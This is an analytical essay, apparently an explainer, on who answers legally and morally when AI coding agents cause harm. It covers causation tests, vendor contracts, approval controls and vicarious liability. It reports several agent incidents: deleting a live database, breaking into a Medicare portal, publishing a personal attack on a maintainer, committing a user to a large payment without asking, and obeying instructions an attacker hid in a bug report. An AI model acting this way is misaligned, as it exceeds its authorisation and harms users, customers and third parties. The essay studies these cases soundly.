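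Daniel Tigard, in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), denies that responsibility is hard to place. Holding someone responsible can mean asking for reasons, or demanding that they make amends and do better, and neither requires first proving that they controlled the event. AI Futures' *AI and Moral Responsibility* gives a historical parallel. When automatic lifts replaced those with human operators, responsibility for accidents moved to the manufacturer, the building's owner or a careless passenger, depending on what had gone wrong, and nobody complained of a gap. Matthias could fairly reply that those lifts followed fixed instructions. Even so, customers can still demand an explanation and a repair from the ticket company, whatever its engineers foresaw. Tigard's argument works well for accountability but less well for culpability, because someone can owe an answer without being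 guilty.

Another reply places the fault earlier. A drunk driver may have no real control when she hits somebody, but she had control when she decided to drink and drive. Similarly, a company that gives an unpredictable agent access to its live database has chosen to accept the unpredictability. Matthias partly concedes this in a footnote, allowing that the lift's manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning.

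This reply covers most of the incidents so far, since somebody had skipped a fairly ordinary precaution. But taken further, it would imply that everyone who uses an agent deserves blame for anything it does, however careful they were, just because they knew that agents sometimes misbehave. To blame someone fairly, we have to identify a known kind of risk and a reasonable precaution that she skipped. Harm that occurs despite reasonable precautions may leave a genuine gap in culpability.

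Some philosophers accept that remainder. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, whose argument Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss, compare AI with bridges, which occasionally collapse without anyone being culpable. People accept this as long as the risk is as low as technology allows, both overall and for each person exposed to it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some gaps are acceptable, but object that the comparison assumes a standard of reasonable care, which exists for bridge builders but is in dispute for AI.

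John Danaher goes further in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022). He argues that it can be good to hand machines a few tragic choices, in which every option wrongs somebody, to spare people the burden of having chosen. That might be a reason to let a machine allocate scarce hospital beds, but it has little to do with a deleted database, because a company can usually prevent the deletion without wronging anyone.

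### One deletion, four contributors

In a hypothetical case, a manager at a ticket company asks a coding agent to "clear out the old orders", meaning old test orders. Months earlier, an administrator had given the agent a key to both the live database and the test copy, because one key was quicker to set up than two. The agent writes a script that deletes every order more than a year old from both databases. An engineer looks at the script for twenty seconds and approves it. The vendor's tool then runs the bulk deletion without asking for further confirmation, as it does by default. Buyers who booked more than a year ahead lose their tickets.

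Each contribution would have been harmless without the others. If the manager had written "test orders", the agent would have left the live ones alone. A narrower key would have confined the script to the test copy. The engineer would have stopped if the prompt had named the live database, or after reading the script carefully. Every day, people write vague requests, issue broad keys, design prompts that leave out the database name, and approve scripts they have only skimmed, all without losing any data.

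The usual test of causation asks whether the harm would have happened but for the person's conduct. All four contributors meet it here. But the test fails when two people each do enough to cause the harm. Suppose that two engineers approved the script at the same moment, and that the company's rules required only one approval. The script would still have run if only one of them had approved it, so the but-for test wrongly implies that neither approval caused the deletion.

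The legal scholar Richard Wright developed a better test in the 1980s, building on work by H.L.A. Hart and Tony Honoré that Thompson also uses. Under his NESS test, a condition is a cause if it is a *necessary element of a sufficient set*. It must belong to a set of conditions that were actually present and together were enough to produce the outcome, and the set must no longer be enough without it.

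Let *I* be the vague instruction, *K* the broad key, *D* the permissive default and *A* the hasty approval, and let *B* stand for the background, including the agent's reading of its instruction. The set {*B*, *I*, *K*, *D*, *A*} is sufficient for the deletion. Take away *I*, *K*, *D* or *A*, and the rest is not sufficient, so all four are causes. With two approvals, *A*₁ and *A*₂, there are two sufficient sets:

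- {*B*, *I*, *K*, *D*, *A*₁}
- {*B*, *I*, *K*, *D*, *A*₂}

Each approval is necessary to the set that contains it, so both engineers helped to cause the deletion.

The test gives only a yes or a no, so it cannot show that the key mattered more than the default. Many factors also pass it, including the agent's reading of "old orders", which brings in the model developer, and the innocent fact that the company kept its orders in a database.

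Narrowing this long list of causes to the people who deserve blame requires Thompson's condition about ignorance and compulsion. He borrows the philosopher Joel Feinberg's distinction between being one causal factor among many and being the one people cite as *the* cause. Whom they cite depends partly on who didn't act as their position required. Suppose the administrator had ignored a company rule about separate keys, the vendor had already received complaints about its default, and the engineer had sixty other changes to approve that day. The administrator and the vendor would then seem more to blame than the engineer. Different facts would change that order, but the result of the NESS test would stay the same.

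### Shares, proof and deterrence

This reasoning allows all four to be fully responsible for the lost tickets. Blaming the administrator does not make the vendor less blameworthy. *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* (Braham and van Hees, 2009) calls it "too quick" to conclude that joint action leaves a shortfall in individual responsibility. Courts have a comparable idea in joint and several liability. As Open Casebook's *Causation* explains, each wrongdoer can owe up to the whole loss, but the victim cannot collect more than the total loss.

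Holding all four fully responsible does not settle who pays. If the lost tickets cost $200,000, the four might pay $50,000 each or leave the bill to the vendor. *The Problem of Many Hands* (Thompson, 2004) holds that one official can be more responsible than another without having to pay a proportionate share of the compensation. Lawmakers and the parties to a contract have to choose a rule for dividing the loss, and they may care as much about who can afford it as about who was at fault.

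Fault is also hard to prove. A real ticket buyer would not have the invented case's full account of what everybody knew and did. She would see only that her ticket was gone. The company holds the record of approvals, the vendor holds the earlier complaints, and perhaps nobody can explain why the agent interpreted its instruction so broadly. Cooper and colleagues favour strict liability, which does not require proof of carelessness, for a range of harms with many contributors. They would place it on whoever is best able to prevent the harm.

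The party best able to prevent a repeat need not be the one who behaved worst. Suppose an engineer approved an AI agent's script without opening it, though she wasn't busy, and everyone agrees that she was the most careless person involved. Dismissing her might make her colleagues read more closely for a while. If the vendor changed the tool's default, the tool would prompt users before acting on a vague instruction at every company that uses it.

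## What do vendors' contracts and platform controls say about who answers?

In the ticket example, the company and the vendor divided much of the loss in advance, when the company accepted the vendor's terms of service. Those terms set out what each side is responsible for and how much the company can recover. The platform's settings separately specify who must approve a change before it merges. Lawyers write the terms and engineers write the settings, and neither refers to the other.

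### Customers own the code and carry the risk

*Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (Treude, 2026) examines 14 policy documents that governed nine AI coding tools in February 2026, including GitHub Copilot, Claude, Cursor and Replit. Although the vendors differ on many points, each gives the customer whatever rights it has in the output and makes the customer responsible for checking that the output is correct and lawful. OpenAI, for example, tells users that they own the output and must evaluate its accuracy, with human review where appropriate.

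Treude thinks this exchange suited tools that suggested code to a programmer who was watching. It suits agents less well, because the terms treat everything an agent does as the user's own act, however little the user knew about it. That is a fair criticism of the wording, but it doesn't show that the vendor should pay instead. A company that hires a human contractor also remains answerable to its customers for the contractor's work. But the company can often recover its loss from the contractor, while vendors of coding agents have mostly ruled that out.

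Some vendors go further and require users to indemnify them, which means covering the vendor's losses or legal costs. In the terms that Treude read, Replit's users had to cover "any loss or damage" that Replit suffered because of their use of the platform. JetBrains' users had to cover claims about their inputs and outputs, which could include a claim that generated code caused damage. Cursor's indemnity was narrower, covering claims about unauthorised use, violations of law or other people's rights, and material the user had submitted.

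Vendors have begun to cover agents in their terms, and make the user responsible for those as well. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, have a section on its personal agents, Dots, and "related agentic features". Users are responsible for the actions these agents take, and must provide "oversight appropriate to the task and its potential consequences". It is unclear whether that section covers Codex, which has its own short section warning only that generated code may be subject to other people's licences.

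In June 2025, Cursor added its warning that users bear all the risks of AI suggestions, according to *Cursor details AI limitations and forbids some prompts* (Schneider, 2025). The clause was still in the 3 September 2026 version quoted in ConductAtlas' *Provision record*. Cognition's *Enterprise Terms of Service*, which cover the coding agent Devin, make the customer responsible for all uses of the service that result directly or indirectly from the customer's access.

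### Indemnities for copyright claims, not outages

Vendors do indemnify their business customers against a different kind of loss, lawsuits claiming that a tool's output copied someone's protected work. Many companies feared such lawsuits when they first adopted these tools. By the end of 2023, Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and several others had promised to cover these claims, though generally not for users of free versions, according to JD Supra's *Anthropic Joins the Party, Offers Copyright Shield to Enterprise AI Customers*.

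OpenAI indemnifies business customers against claims that their use of its output infringes someone's intellectual property rights, and Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* contain a similar promise. Neither indemnity applies if a ticket buyer sues the ticket company because an agent deleted her booking.

Even copyright protection has strict conditions. OpenAI will not cover a customer who ignored or turned off its safety features, modified the output, or combined it with other companies' products. Programmers both modify most generated code and combine it with other companies' products. Anthropic's comparable exclusions apply only to the extent that the claim arises from the modification or combination. Under Microsoft's *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations*, protection for GitHub's products depends on how the customer has set a filter for duplicated code.

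Anthropic's commercial terms limit what a customer can recover for losses outside the indemnity. Neither side is liable to the other for indirect losses, including lost profits, revenue and data. For other losses, the customer can recover no more than the fees it paid in the previous 12 months. This cap applies to claims of negligence and strict product liability as well as breach of contract.

Suppose the ticket company paid $12,000 in fees that year, and an agent's mistake cost it $150,000 in lost sales and $50,000 in repairs. It would first need a legal ground for its claim, which is difficult because Anthropic supplies the service "as is" and without a warranty. If it succeeded, the exclusions would probably bar recovery of the lost sales and perhaps some of the repairs. It would recover at most $12,000 and bear at least 94% of the loss.

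OpenAI's May 2025 business agreement was slightly more generous. It warranted that the services would match their documentation in all material respects, which gave customers grounds to sue if they didn't. It also capped liability at 12 months' payments, but lifted the cap for gross negligence (extreme carelessness) and wilful misconduct. Large customers can sometimes negotiate better terms, but those contracts are rarely public.

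Individuals get less protection under Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), which cover personal plans such as Claude Pro. The terms make the user responsible for every action the service takes on her behalf, including "software manipulation" and "system interactions". They exclude Anthropic's liability for direct and indirect damages as far as the law allows, and cap any remaining liability at the user's last six months of fees or $100, whichever is greater. The user must also indemnify Anthropic against claims arising from her use of the service or from any product she builds with it. A freelance programmer could therefore have to pay Anthropic's legal costs if she used such a plan to build a client's website and the site's users sued Anthropic.

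The separate European version of Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) is milder, mainly because the law there requires it to be.

| Terms | Claims the vendor covers for the customer | Claims the customer covers for the vendor | Cap on the vendor's other liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, commercial | Intellectual property | The customer's inputs and data; prohibited uses | 12 months' fees |
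| OpenAI, business, May 2025 | Intellectual property | The customer's applications and content; uses that break the agreement | 12 months' fees, but no cap for gross negligence or wilful misconduct |
| Anthropic, consumer, standard version | None | Almost any claim arising from the user's use of the service | Six months' fees or $100, whichever is greater |
| Anthropic, consumer, European version | None | No general indemnity | Six months' fees or €100, whichever is greater, but no cap for injury caused by negligence, or for fraud |

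So the person with the least money makes the broadest promise to the vendor. Low liability caps may also give vendors less reason to prevent losses, although a vendor whose agents delete data also risks losing customers.

### Which checks are compulsory, and who performs them?

The contracts require customers to check an agent's work, but the software may or may not enforce this. Farrag and Saber compared the contracts with the software, archiving 121 items, most of them as published in mid-August 2026. The items included the documentation for GitHub's Copilot cloud agent, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code, the GitHub controls that apply to any agent's work, and 18 policy documents from seven companies.

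At each of the nine steps from request to live software, they looked for five things:

- Authority: who may take the step.
- Execution: who took it, and under whose name.
- Verification: who must check it, and whether anything forces them to.
- Consequence: whom the contract makes responsible for the output.
- Record: what trace the step leaves.

Farrag and Saber classify verification by whether the software stops until the check is done and whether a person does the check. The table gives examples of each combination. Writers on AI governance usually rank verification on a single scale, by how closely a person supervises the machine. Farrag and Saber also started with a single scale, but abandoned it because it had no place for a product that blocks a change until a machine approves it.

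| | A person checks | A machine checks |
|---|---|---|
| The software waits for the check | A colleague's approval, if the company requires one; Devin's prompt before it deploys to its own hosting | Cursor's agent that approves low-risk changes; automated tests that a change must pass |
| The software does not wait | Written advice to review before merging | Review agents that comment on changes, such as Cursor's Bugbot |

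Even a control in the top left can be weaker than it looks. GitHub prevents the person who assigned a task to its agent from approving the result, so that a colleague has to look at the change, but this only matters if the company has turned on required approvals. GitHub's agent also cannot merge its own pull request, but another GitHub feature lets a user tell an agent session to fix whatever is blocking a pull request and then merge it.

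Claude Code has an "auto mode" in which a second AI model, rather than the user, reviews each action. By default, this model blocks production deployments and the merging of any pull request that no human has approved. A person can override the block. Auto mode is the default for people working at a terminal on some plans, but it is not the default for unattended runs.

Of the 18 mechanisms that Farrag and Saber list, 15 make the software wait for a check. Customers can turn 13 of those 15 on or off, or let someone bypass them. For nine of the 15, the vendor does not fully state the default, so a company may not be able to tell from the documentation which checks apply by default. In a dispute, the vendor can truthfully say that the controls were available, and the customer can say that no one told it they were off.

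Some vendors ask customers to loosen their own rules. Cursor's merge queue, which merges changes in order, needs permission to bypass a project's merge restrictions. If GitHub's agent is blocked by a company's rule about who may write code, GitHub suggests adding the agent to the list of accounts that can bypass the rule.

### When the vendor's own agent does the checking

Cursor's contract and one of its products conflict most clearly over who checks the code. Under clause 1.4 of Cursor's terms, the user is responsible for evaluating the AI's suggestions and bears all the risks of using them. Yet Cursor's *PR Routing & Approval* describes an agent that can approve low-risk pull requests that meet the customer's criteria. The agent considers the customer's policy files, its own risk assessment, and other AI reviewers' findings.

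Under a template in Cursor's *Assign PR reviewers*, the agent approves very low-risk changes, and approves low-risk changes unless something is unclear. It assigns human reviewers to medium-risk changes. If a change becomes riskier after approval, the agent must reassess it and withdraw the approval if necessary. Cursor also tells customers that the product does not replace a full code review.

This is probably legally consistent, because someone who has a duty to evaluate code can usually delegate the task and keep the duty. Farrag and Saber accept that reading but object that nobody can tell from an approval whether the customer did any evaluating. Under clause 1.7 of Cursor's *Terms of Service*, customers also accept the risk of letting an agent run code without review and are responsible for having safeguards and monitoring in place. But approving a pull request does not ordinarily count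 as running code, so this clause may not cover the approving agent either.

Suppose Cursor's agent rates a change to the ticket site as low-risk and approves it, and the change then charges every buyer twice. Cursor's product made the misjudgement, using a threshold that the ticket company chose. Under clause 1.4, the ticket company bears the risk. That may be defensible if the company set a careless threshold, but much less so if the agent rated a dangerous change as safe, because the company cannot see or correct how the model judges risk.

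Other companies sell the same service. cubic's *Auto approval* describes a trial mode that only shows what the tool would have approved and a live mode that submits a real approval on GitHub. Greptile's *Auto-approve PRs* describes a test version that approves a change only after the company's AI reviewer gives it the highest score. GitHub announced on 1 September 2026 that administrators could let its review agent's sign-off count as an approval. The setting is off by default.

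### An agent in the manual, an output in the contract

GitHub's documentation describes an agent that writes code, saves it to the repository and opens pull requests, but the AI section of its main terms does not mention agents or autonomous action. The terms make individual users responsible for reviewing, testing and validating "output". The clause that comes closest to covering agents concerns machine accounts, which a person sets up for a program to use. It makes the account's owner ultimately responsible for what the machine does.

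GitHub's AI terms for large customers use the word "agent" only for agents that the customer builds or installs from a template. Farrag and Saber searched those terms for 21 expressions of a duty to check output, such as "verify" and "test", and found none. Two other agreements for large customers each contain one of these expressions, but neither imposes such a duty. So these documents don't require large customers to test an agent's work, although individual programmers promise GitHub that they will do so.

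Business contracts may omit such duties because they leave them to general commercial law. That doesn't fit every vendor, since Anthropic puts a duty to check in both its consumer and its commercial terms. GitHub's agreement refers to Microsoft's product terms, which may contain the duty but which the two researchers did not collect. A company that deploys untested code may be negligent whether or not its contract mentions testing.

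None of the 18 policy documents assigns responsibility at any particular step of the work. Farrag and Saber searched them for words naming the nine steps. Words for five of the steps never appeared, and words for the other four appeared only in unrelated senses. "Assignment", for example, meant transferring the contract to another company, and "approval" meant agreeing to things such as a legal settlement. The documents therefore don't specify whether the engineer who assigned the task or the colleague who approved the result should have caught a fault.

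### Whose name is on the change?

The tools differ in how they record who wrote the code. GitHub lists its Copilot agent as the author of the agent's changes and the engineer who assigned the task as co-author, and it links to the log of the agent's session. Devin saves changes under a bot's name. Claude Code names the AI model in a co-author line, which the user can remove, and replies to reviewers from the engineer's own account with a label in the text. Cursor's cloud agents add a digital signature confirming that the change came from Cursor, but the company does not document whether the agent or the engineer counts as the author.

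Someone investigating an outage at a company that uses several of these tools could easily misread the commit history, because an AI may have written code that doesn't name one, and an engineer listed as co-author may have written none of it.

GitHub's audit log might also show an engineer's account approving a change she never saw. The log can mark an action as an agent's, but some Cursor automations run under the account of the user who set them up. Farrag and Saber found no documentation that GitHub would mark those automations' actions as an agent's.

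They also find, more broadly, that no record described in the documentation shows that anyone carried out the checking the contracts require. GitHub's audit log records that someone submitted a review, but according to its documentation, it has no field for whether the reviewer approved the change or only commented, or for what the reviewer examined. These entries expire after 180 days. The pull request's page normally still shows who approved it, but not why.

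In a dispute, a vendor might argue that the ticket company failed to evaluate the code. The company can produce an approval, but the vendor can answer that it shows only that someone clicked a button. The company could keep better evidence, such as test results or a reviewer's written notes, but if it required a note on every change, engineers might write notes just to satisfy the rule. Studies of what reviewers find suggest that ordinary review comments would not provide the missing evidence, since most of them are not about defects.

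Farrag and Saber based this finding on documents. They did not observe what companies do or identify a dispute whose outcome depended on a missing record. They chose four prominent tools and left out others, including Codex. Their classification of the mechanisms seems reliable, because an independent coder agreed with 23 of 25 decisions. Their claims that something is missing from the documentation are less reliable. Other readers refuted five of the original eight such claims about particular tools by finding the relevant passage. A second reading of the same pages did not refute the claim about records of checking, but a vendor could have documented such a record elsewhere.

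### What a contract cannot settle

A contract binds only the parties to it, a principle lawyers call privity. So if an agent's change lets thieves steal card numbers from the ticket site and a bank refunds the cardholders, the cap in the vendor's terms does not limit what the bank can claim from the vendor. The bank would still need a legal ground for its claim, which is harder to find because its loss is purely financial.

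The contract may still affect who ultimately pays. If the bank won against the vendor, the vendor could seek reimbursement from its customer under any indemnity in their contract. Under Anthropic's standard consumer terms, the user would have promised to cover almost any such claim. Under the commercial terms, the claim would have to relate to the customer's inputs or data, or to a prohibited use. An agent nearly always acts on some instruction, so a vendor might argue that almost any claim relates to an input, but it is uncertain whether a court or arbitrator would accept that. Even if the indemnity applied, the vendor could recover from a small firm only what the firm was able to pay.

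Parties to a contract can benefit outsiders but can't take away their rights. For example, Anthropic's consumer disclaimers also protect its suppliers and affiliates. A customer's engineers are usually outsiders too, because the customer is the company that employs them. The vendor's terms make that company responsible for the output and leave open whether the engineer who approved it should answer to her employer.

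Some disclaimers have no legal effect, even between the vendor and its customer. Anthropic's standard consumer terms say only that some places do not allow them. Under the European version, Anthropic does not limit its liability for death or injury caused by its negligence, for fraud, or for anything else the law forbids it to exclude. European consumers also keep their legal right to a service of satisfactory quality that is fit for its purpose. But these terms forbid commercial use, so they would not help a business whose database an agent had deleted.

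Businesses also have some protection, though less. In Britain, the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 prevents a business from excluding liability for death or injury caused by its negligence, and allows it to exclude liability for other losses from negligence only if the term is reasonable. California's civil code voids contracts that exempt a party from responsibility for its own fraud or wilful injury. Most failures of coding agents involve neither, so a business customer governed by California law would probably need another reason to challenge the liability cap.

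Anthropic's commercial terms and OpenAI's 2025 agreement both send disputes to binding arbitration. A private arbitrator decides the case and usually publishes nothing, so the public might never learn how such an argument turned out.

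## On what legal grounds does the deploying organisation answer?

A customer suing the company that ran the agent often has the simplest legal ground, breach of contract, because the company promised her something and didn't deliver it. If a ticket site charges her twice, she can demand the second payment back, whether a person or an agent wrote the faulty code. Strangers, such as an injured pedestrian, and customers whose contracts cap what they can recover may have to turn to tort, the law of civil wrongs other than breach of contract.

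### Answering for an employee

Companies act through their workers, and courts have long made them pay when those workers wrongfully hurt somebody. This is vicarious liability, which American lawyers also call respondeat superior, Latin for "let the master answer". The employer need not have done anything wrong itself. The victim has to establish three things:

1. A qualifying relationship. The wrongdoer was an employee, or something close to one. An independent contractor normally doesn't count, and courts look at the contract and at how much control the company had, as Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, explain.
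2. A wrong by the worker. She must have committed a tort herself, such as negligence. If she took reasonable care and harm followed anyway, the employer has nothing to answer for.
3. A link to the job. The wrong must be closely enough connected with her work. American courts ask whether she acted within the "scope of employment".

Judges and scholars usually justify this rule by the employer's control over the work, its benefit from the work, its ability to pay, and the incentive liability gives it to prevent harm. Some of these justifications apply better than others when the worker is software.

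An employer chooses, trains and directs its staff. A deploying organisation directs a coding agent through the tasks and access keys it provides. It can log every command the agent runs, which it could hardly do with a person, but it can't retrain the model.

The argument from benefit is that whoever profits from the work should also bear the losses it causes. This applies whether people or software do the work, but it doesn't single out the deploying organisation, because the vendor and the model developer profit too. Ability to pay is a stronger reason to hold the organisation liable for an agent than for a programmer, since few programmers could pay for a destroyed database and an agent owns nothing. However, a very small company that runs many agents with little money may be unable to pay either.

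Liability gives an employer a reason to supervise an AI agent, as it does with a human worker. But a human worker also worries about her own job, savings and reputation. Kolt (2026) points out in *Governing AI Agents* that AI agents don't by default value money or freedom, so a penalty gives them no reason to behave. Giving agents such values could backfire, because an agent that cared about its own resources might put them ahead of its user's interests.

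The American judge Henry Friendly preferred another justification. In *Bushey v. United States* (1968), a drunken sailor returning to his ship turned some wheels on the wall of a dry dock and flooded it. Friendly held the government liable because an enterprise can't fairly disown accidents that are characteristic of its activities. On that reasoning, a company that gives coding agents access to live systems should answer for their mistaken deletions, whether or not liability would have made anyone more careful.

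### Software commits no wrong

Most of these reasons concern the employer, so they still apply when the worker is a program. The formal obstacle is the second requirement, that the worker committed a wrong.

In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led body that promotes the use of English law for new technology, published a legal statement by leading technology barristers on unintentional harm caused by AI. The Taskforce reasons that a party can be vicariously liable only for another legal person that is itself liable. An AI system is not a legal person and can't be liable, so nobody can be vicariously liable for what it does. The statement doesn't bind any court, but the law firm Mishcon de Reya expects judges to consider it and probably to find it persuasive (*AI and liability*, 2026).

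An employer can be vicariously liable for an employee's careless use of AI. Whittaker, who was a member of the expert group that supported the drafting, writes in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that the analysis is the same as for anything else an employee does at work.

Suppose an engineer at the ticket company approves a change to the payment system without opening it, and thieves use a flaw in it to steal card numbers. If she owed the cardholders a duty of care and a reasonable engineer would have read the change, she was negligent and the company is liable for her negligence. She is also personally liable, although most victims would rather sue the company because it has more money.

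This gives a victim's lawyer a reason to look for a careless employee. The record of approvals is an obvious place to start, and under Amazon's reported sign-off rule it would include a senior engineer's name. But if one agent writes the change, another approves it and the platform merges it, there may be no employee whose carelessness at that stage caused the harm. A company could then reduce its vicarious liability by removing people from the process. Kolt quotes a similar warning about agency law, the law on acting for somebody else, that if liability depends on control, operators could avoid it by failing to control their programs.

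### Duties that stay with the organisation

English law has an exception that covers some of these cases. Under a non-delegable duty, an organisation must ensure that whoever does the work takes care, and it stays liable even if it hands the work to an outsider. The Taskforce added these duties to its final statement after consulting on a draft.

Its main example is a National Health Service trust, the public body that runs a hospital, which buys a diagnostic AI tool and uses it on patients. If a defect in the tool harms a patient, the trust can't escape liability by blaming the developer, because diagnosis is an integral part of the care it has undertaken to provide. *You could be liable for not using AI* (Mandagere, 2026) lists two other examples, an employer's duty to provide a safe system of work and highway work that endangers road users.

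*New tech, old law* (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, 2026) notes that the trust could bring a claim for contribution against the developer, in which one liable party asks another to pay a share, unless their contract prevents or limits this. A liability cap like those in vendors' standard terms could therefore leave the trust with most of the bill even if the developer was at fault.

Mishcon de Reya reads the statement as meaning that an organisation with such a duty is likely to be liable even if it was not negligent in allowing the use of AI. That doesn't necessarily make it liable when nobody was careless. In the leading case, *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013), a pupil suffered a serious brain injury during a swimming lesson run by a contractor. Bishop and Richards-Gaskin summarise the rule from that case as making the organisation answerable for the contractor's negligence. If the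 hospital, the tool vendor and the model developer had all taken reasonable care and the software still failed, it is not obvious that anyone would have breached the duty.

Non-delegable duties are also rare. They could matter when a coding agent changes the program that calculates a patient's dose, or the software of a warehouse robot that then hits an employee. They probably wouldn't help someone who lost a concert ticket, or a car rental firm that lost its bookings for a day.

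### The case for treating agents like employees

Suppose an employee carelessly deletes the ticket company's orders, giving a customer a good claim against the company. The next year, the company gives the employee's job to an AI agent, which makes the same mistake. It seems odd that the customer's claim should be weaker because the company replaced the employee.

Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, argue that people generally should not get a lighter duty of care by replacing a human agent with an AI one. They describe AI programs as agents that create risks but lack intentions. In negligence cases, courts already judge conduct without regard to intention, by comparing what someone did with what a reasonable person would have done. Ayres and Balkin would apply such objective standards to AI programs and hold the people and companies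 that use them responsible. The standard could be negligence, strict liability or the especially high duty that a trustee owes, depending on the job.

In *AI Entities as AI Agents* (2020), Anat Lior proposed modelling AI liability on respondeat superior, the doctrine that makes employers liable for wrongs their employees commit in the course of their work. Lior has since argued in *Holding AI Accountable* (2024) that AI has not displaced this or other traditional tort doctrines. In *Employed Algorithms* (2023), Mihailis Diamantis proposes that a corporation should answer for an algorithm as it would for a human employee if it has substantial control over the algorithm and derives substantial benefits from it (Brady discusses his views in *Beyond Respondeat Superior*). This test turns two of the traditional justifications for vicarious liability, control and benefit, into requirements.

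Gervais and Nay (2026) say in *The Phantom Agent* that a court could attribute an agent's conduct to the company that ran it without making the software a legal person. They separate status, which is whether something has rights and duties of its own, from attribution, which is whom the law treats as having acted.

These are mostly arguments about what courts or legislatures should do, whereas the Taskforce describes English law as it stands, so both can be right. Kolt explicitly uses agency law as a model for new rules and does not apply it directly to AI agents. He draws on the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American law. One of its rules makes a principal (the party for whom an agent acts) liable for an agent's wrong if the principal authorised the conduct or later approved it. Another makes the principal liable if its own negligence in selecting, training,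 supervising or otherwise controlling the agent caused the harm. The second rule is easier to adapt to software because it concerns the principal's carelessness rather than the agent's.

### Several masters and nothing to lose

A coding agent takes direction from several companies, unlike an employee, who usually has one employer. Lee (2025) argues in *AI Agents' Shadow Principals* that the companies that design and build an agent keep extensive, largely hidden influence over it even while it acts for its user. She calls these companies shadow principals and finds that agency law has no adequate way to deal with them. Treating PocketOS as the only employer of the agent that deleted its data would leave out Cursor and Anthropic, which also shaped what the agent did.

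Still, in *Viasystems v Thermal Transfer* (2005), the English Court of Appeal held two companies vicariously liable for the same careless fitter's mate, because both had been entitled to control what he was doing. Lee also wants to adapt agency law rather than abandon it. The harder problem is proving control, because a vendor's hidden instructions and a model's training are much less visible to a court than the orders given to a fitter's mate.

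In *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, Cheong, Hua and colleagues raise the broader objection that AI agents can't reliably provide the loyalty, honesty, care and obedience that a human agent owes her principal. An AI agent may follow a stranger's instructions because it can't tell who is entitled to give them, and it can't reliably report what it has done or why. Like Kolt, they also argue that liability can't discipline an AI agent.

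This is a good argument against trusting an agent as one would trust a lawyer or a broker, but a less convincing one against making the deploying organisation pay. The duties that Cheong and colleagues discuss protect the principal from its agent, whereas vicarious liability protects outsiders from both. A stranger whose data leaked is harmed whether or not the agent was loyal to the ticket company. If agents are as unreliable as Cheong and colleagues maintain, there is more reason to want somebody with assets to be liable for the harm agents cause. Although they think the doctrine fits AI badly, they agree with its underlying idea that liability should fall on whoever is best placed to manage the risk.

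### Detours and frolics

If courts did treat agents like employees, they would still have to decide which of an agent's acts belonged to its job. The traditional distinction comes from *Joel v Morison* (1834), in which an English judge told a jury that a master answers for a servant who drives out of his way while on the master's business, but not for one who is "going on a frolic of his own". A minor departure of the first kind is called a detour.

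An auditor at the supermarket chain Morrisons published the payroll details of almost 100,000 colleagues online. In 2020 the UK Supreme Court held that Morrisons was not vicariously liable because he was on a "frolic of his own", pursuing a personal vendetta against the company rather than doing its business.

An employer can be liable for an employee's act even if it had forbidden that act. In *Limpus v London General Omnibus Company* (1862), a bus company had told its drivers not to race or obstruct rival buses. One driver did so anyway and caused an accident. The company had to pay because he was still doing its work, though in a forbidden way. By analogy, a company could not escape liability by showing that it had told its AI agent to leave the live database alone.

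Most known agent failures look like detours, in which the agent uses terrible methods but is still doing its job. The agent at PocketOS was trying to clear an obstacle in its assigned task, and OpenAI's agent broke into the Medicare portal while doing the research on medical spending it had been assigned.

*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) describes a harder case. In February 2026, a software maintainer reported that a coding agent had published a personal attack on him after its proposed code was rejected. The agent's operator had reportedly left it free to find bugs, open pull requests, respond to activity on GitHub and write blog posts, and had not read this post before it appeared. The agent's job included blogging but not attacking the maintainer.

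Yao would have courts use the agent's log to find where it departed from what the user had authorised. In another of his cases, a man asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, and overnight it agreed to a 24,000 Swiss franc sponsorship. Contacting the organisers was within the task, but the agent departed from it when it committed him to the payment without asking. Yao compares such "autonomous drift" with frolic and detour and with strict product liability. A serious enough departure would presumably move the claim from the user towards the company that built the agent.

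Cheong and colleagues see a difficulty with any such comparison, because courts recognise a human frolic by things like drink, fatigue or a personal motive, and an agent has none of these. If a frolic requires private business, an agent can never be on one, and the deploying organisation answers for every wrong. If departing far enough from instructions counts as a frolic, the organisation is excused when its agent strays furthest from them. That would be strange, since the organisation chose to run the agent and decided what it could access.

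Friendly's idea of characteristic risk offers a better test. A court could ask whether departures of this kind are a known hazard of running a coding agent with this access. Mistaken deletions clearly are. The closest parallel to the Morrisons case may be an agent that follows instructions an attacker has hidden in a bug report and sends the attacker customer records, because it is then serving someone else's purpose. But agents are known to be vulnerable to such instructions, so under this test the organisation would often be liable even if its agent had been hijacked.

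### The organisation's own carelessness

A victim can sue the organisation in negligence for its own carelessness, without having to compare the AI agent to an employee. To succeed, she must show that the organisation owed her a duty of care, that it fell short of the required standard, and that this caused her a foreseeable kind of harm. If her loss is purely financial, she usually needs something more to establish the duty, such as a relationship in which the organisation took responsibility for her interests.

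According to Whittaker, the Taskforce's view is that a careless user of AI is likely to be liable for foreseeable harm. The carelessness is human and usually occurs some time before the agent acts. Gabison and Xian distinguish negligent selection (choosing an agent without proper inquiry or giving it an unsuitable task) from negligent supervision (failing to take reasonable care in monitoring and controlling it). When an agent passes work to other agents it has chosen, they think a claim against the human principal is more likely to be for negligent supervision.

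The Taskforce takes a similar approach to false statements by chatbots. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, it suggests looking for carelessness in design, testing and deployment decisions, rather than in the statement itself. Someone harmed by a bad software change could likewise ask what the company failed to do before the agent started. The table gives the likely arguments about four common omissions.

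| What was missing | What the victim could argue | What the organisation could reply |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow credentials | The agent needed to reach only a test copy, and a narrower key was easy to issue | The host didn't make clear how much the key allowed |
| Separate backups | Any company should expect to lose data sometimes, whoever or whatever deletes it | It paid a competent host to keep backups and had no reason to doubt them |
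| A test environment | A trial run would have exposed the fault before customers met it | The fault appeared only under live traffic |
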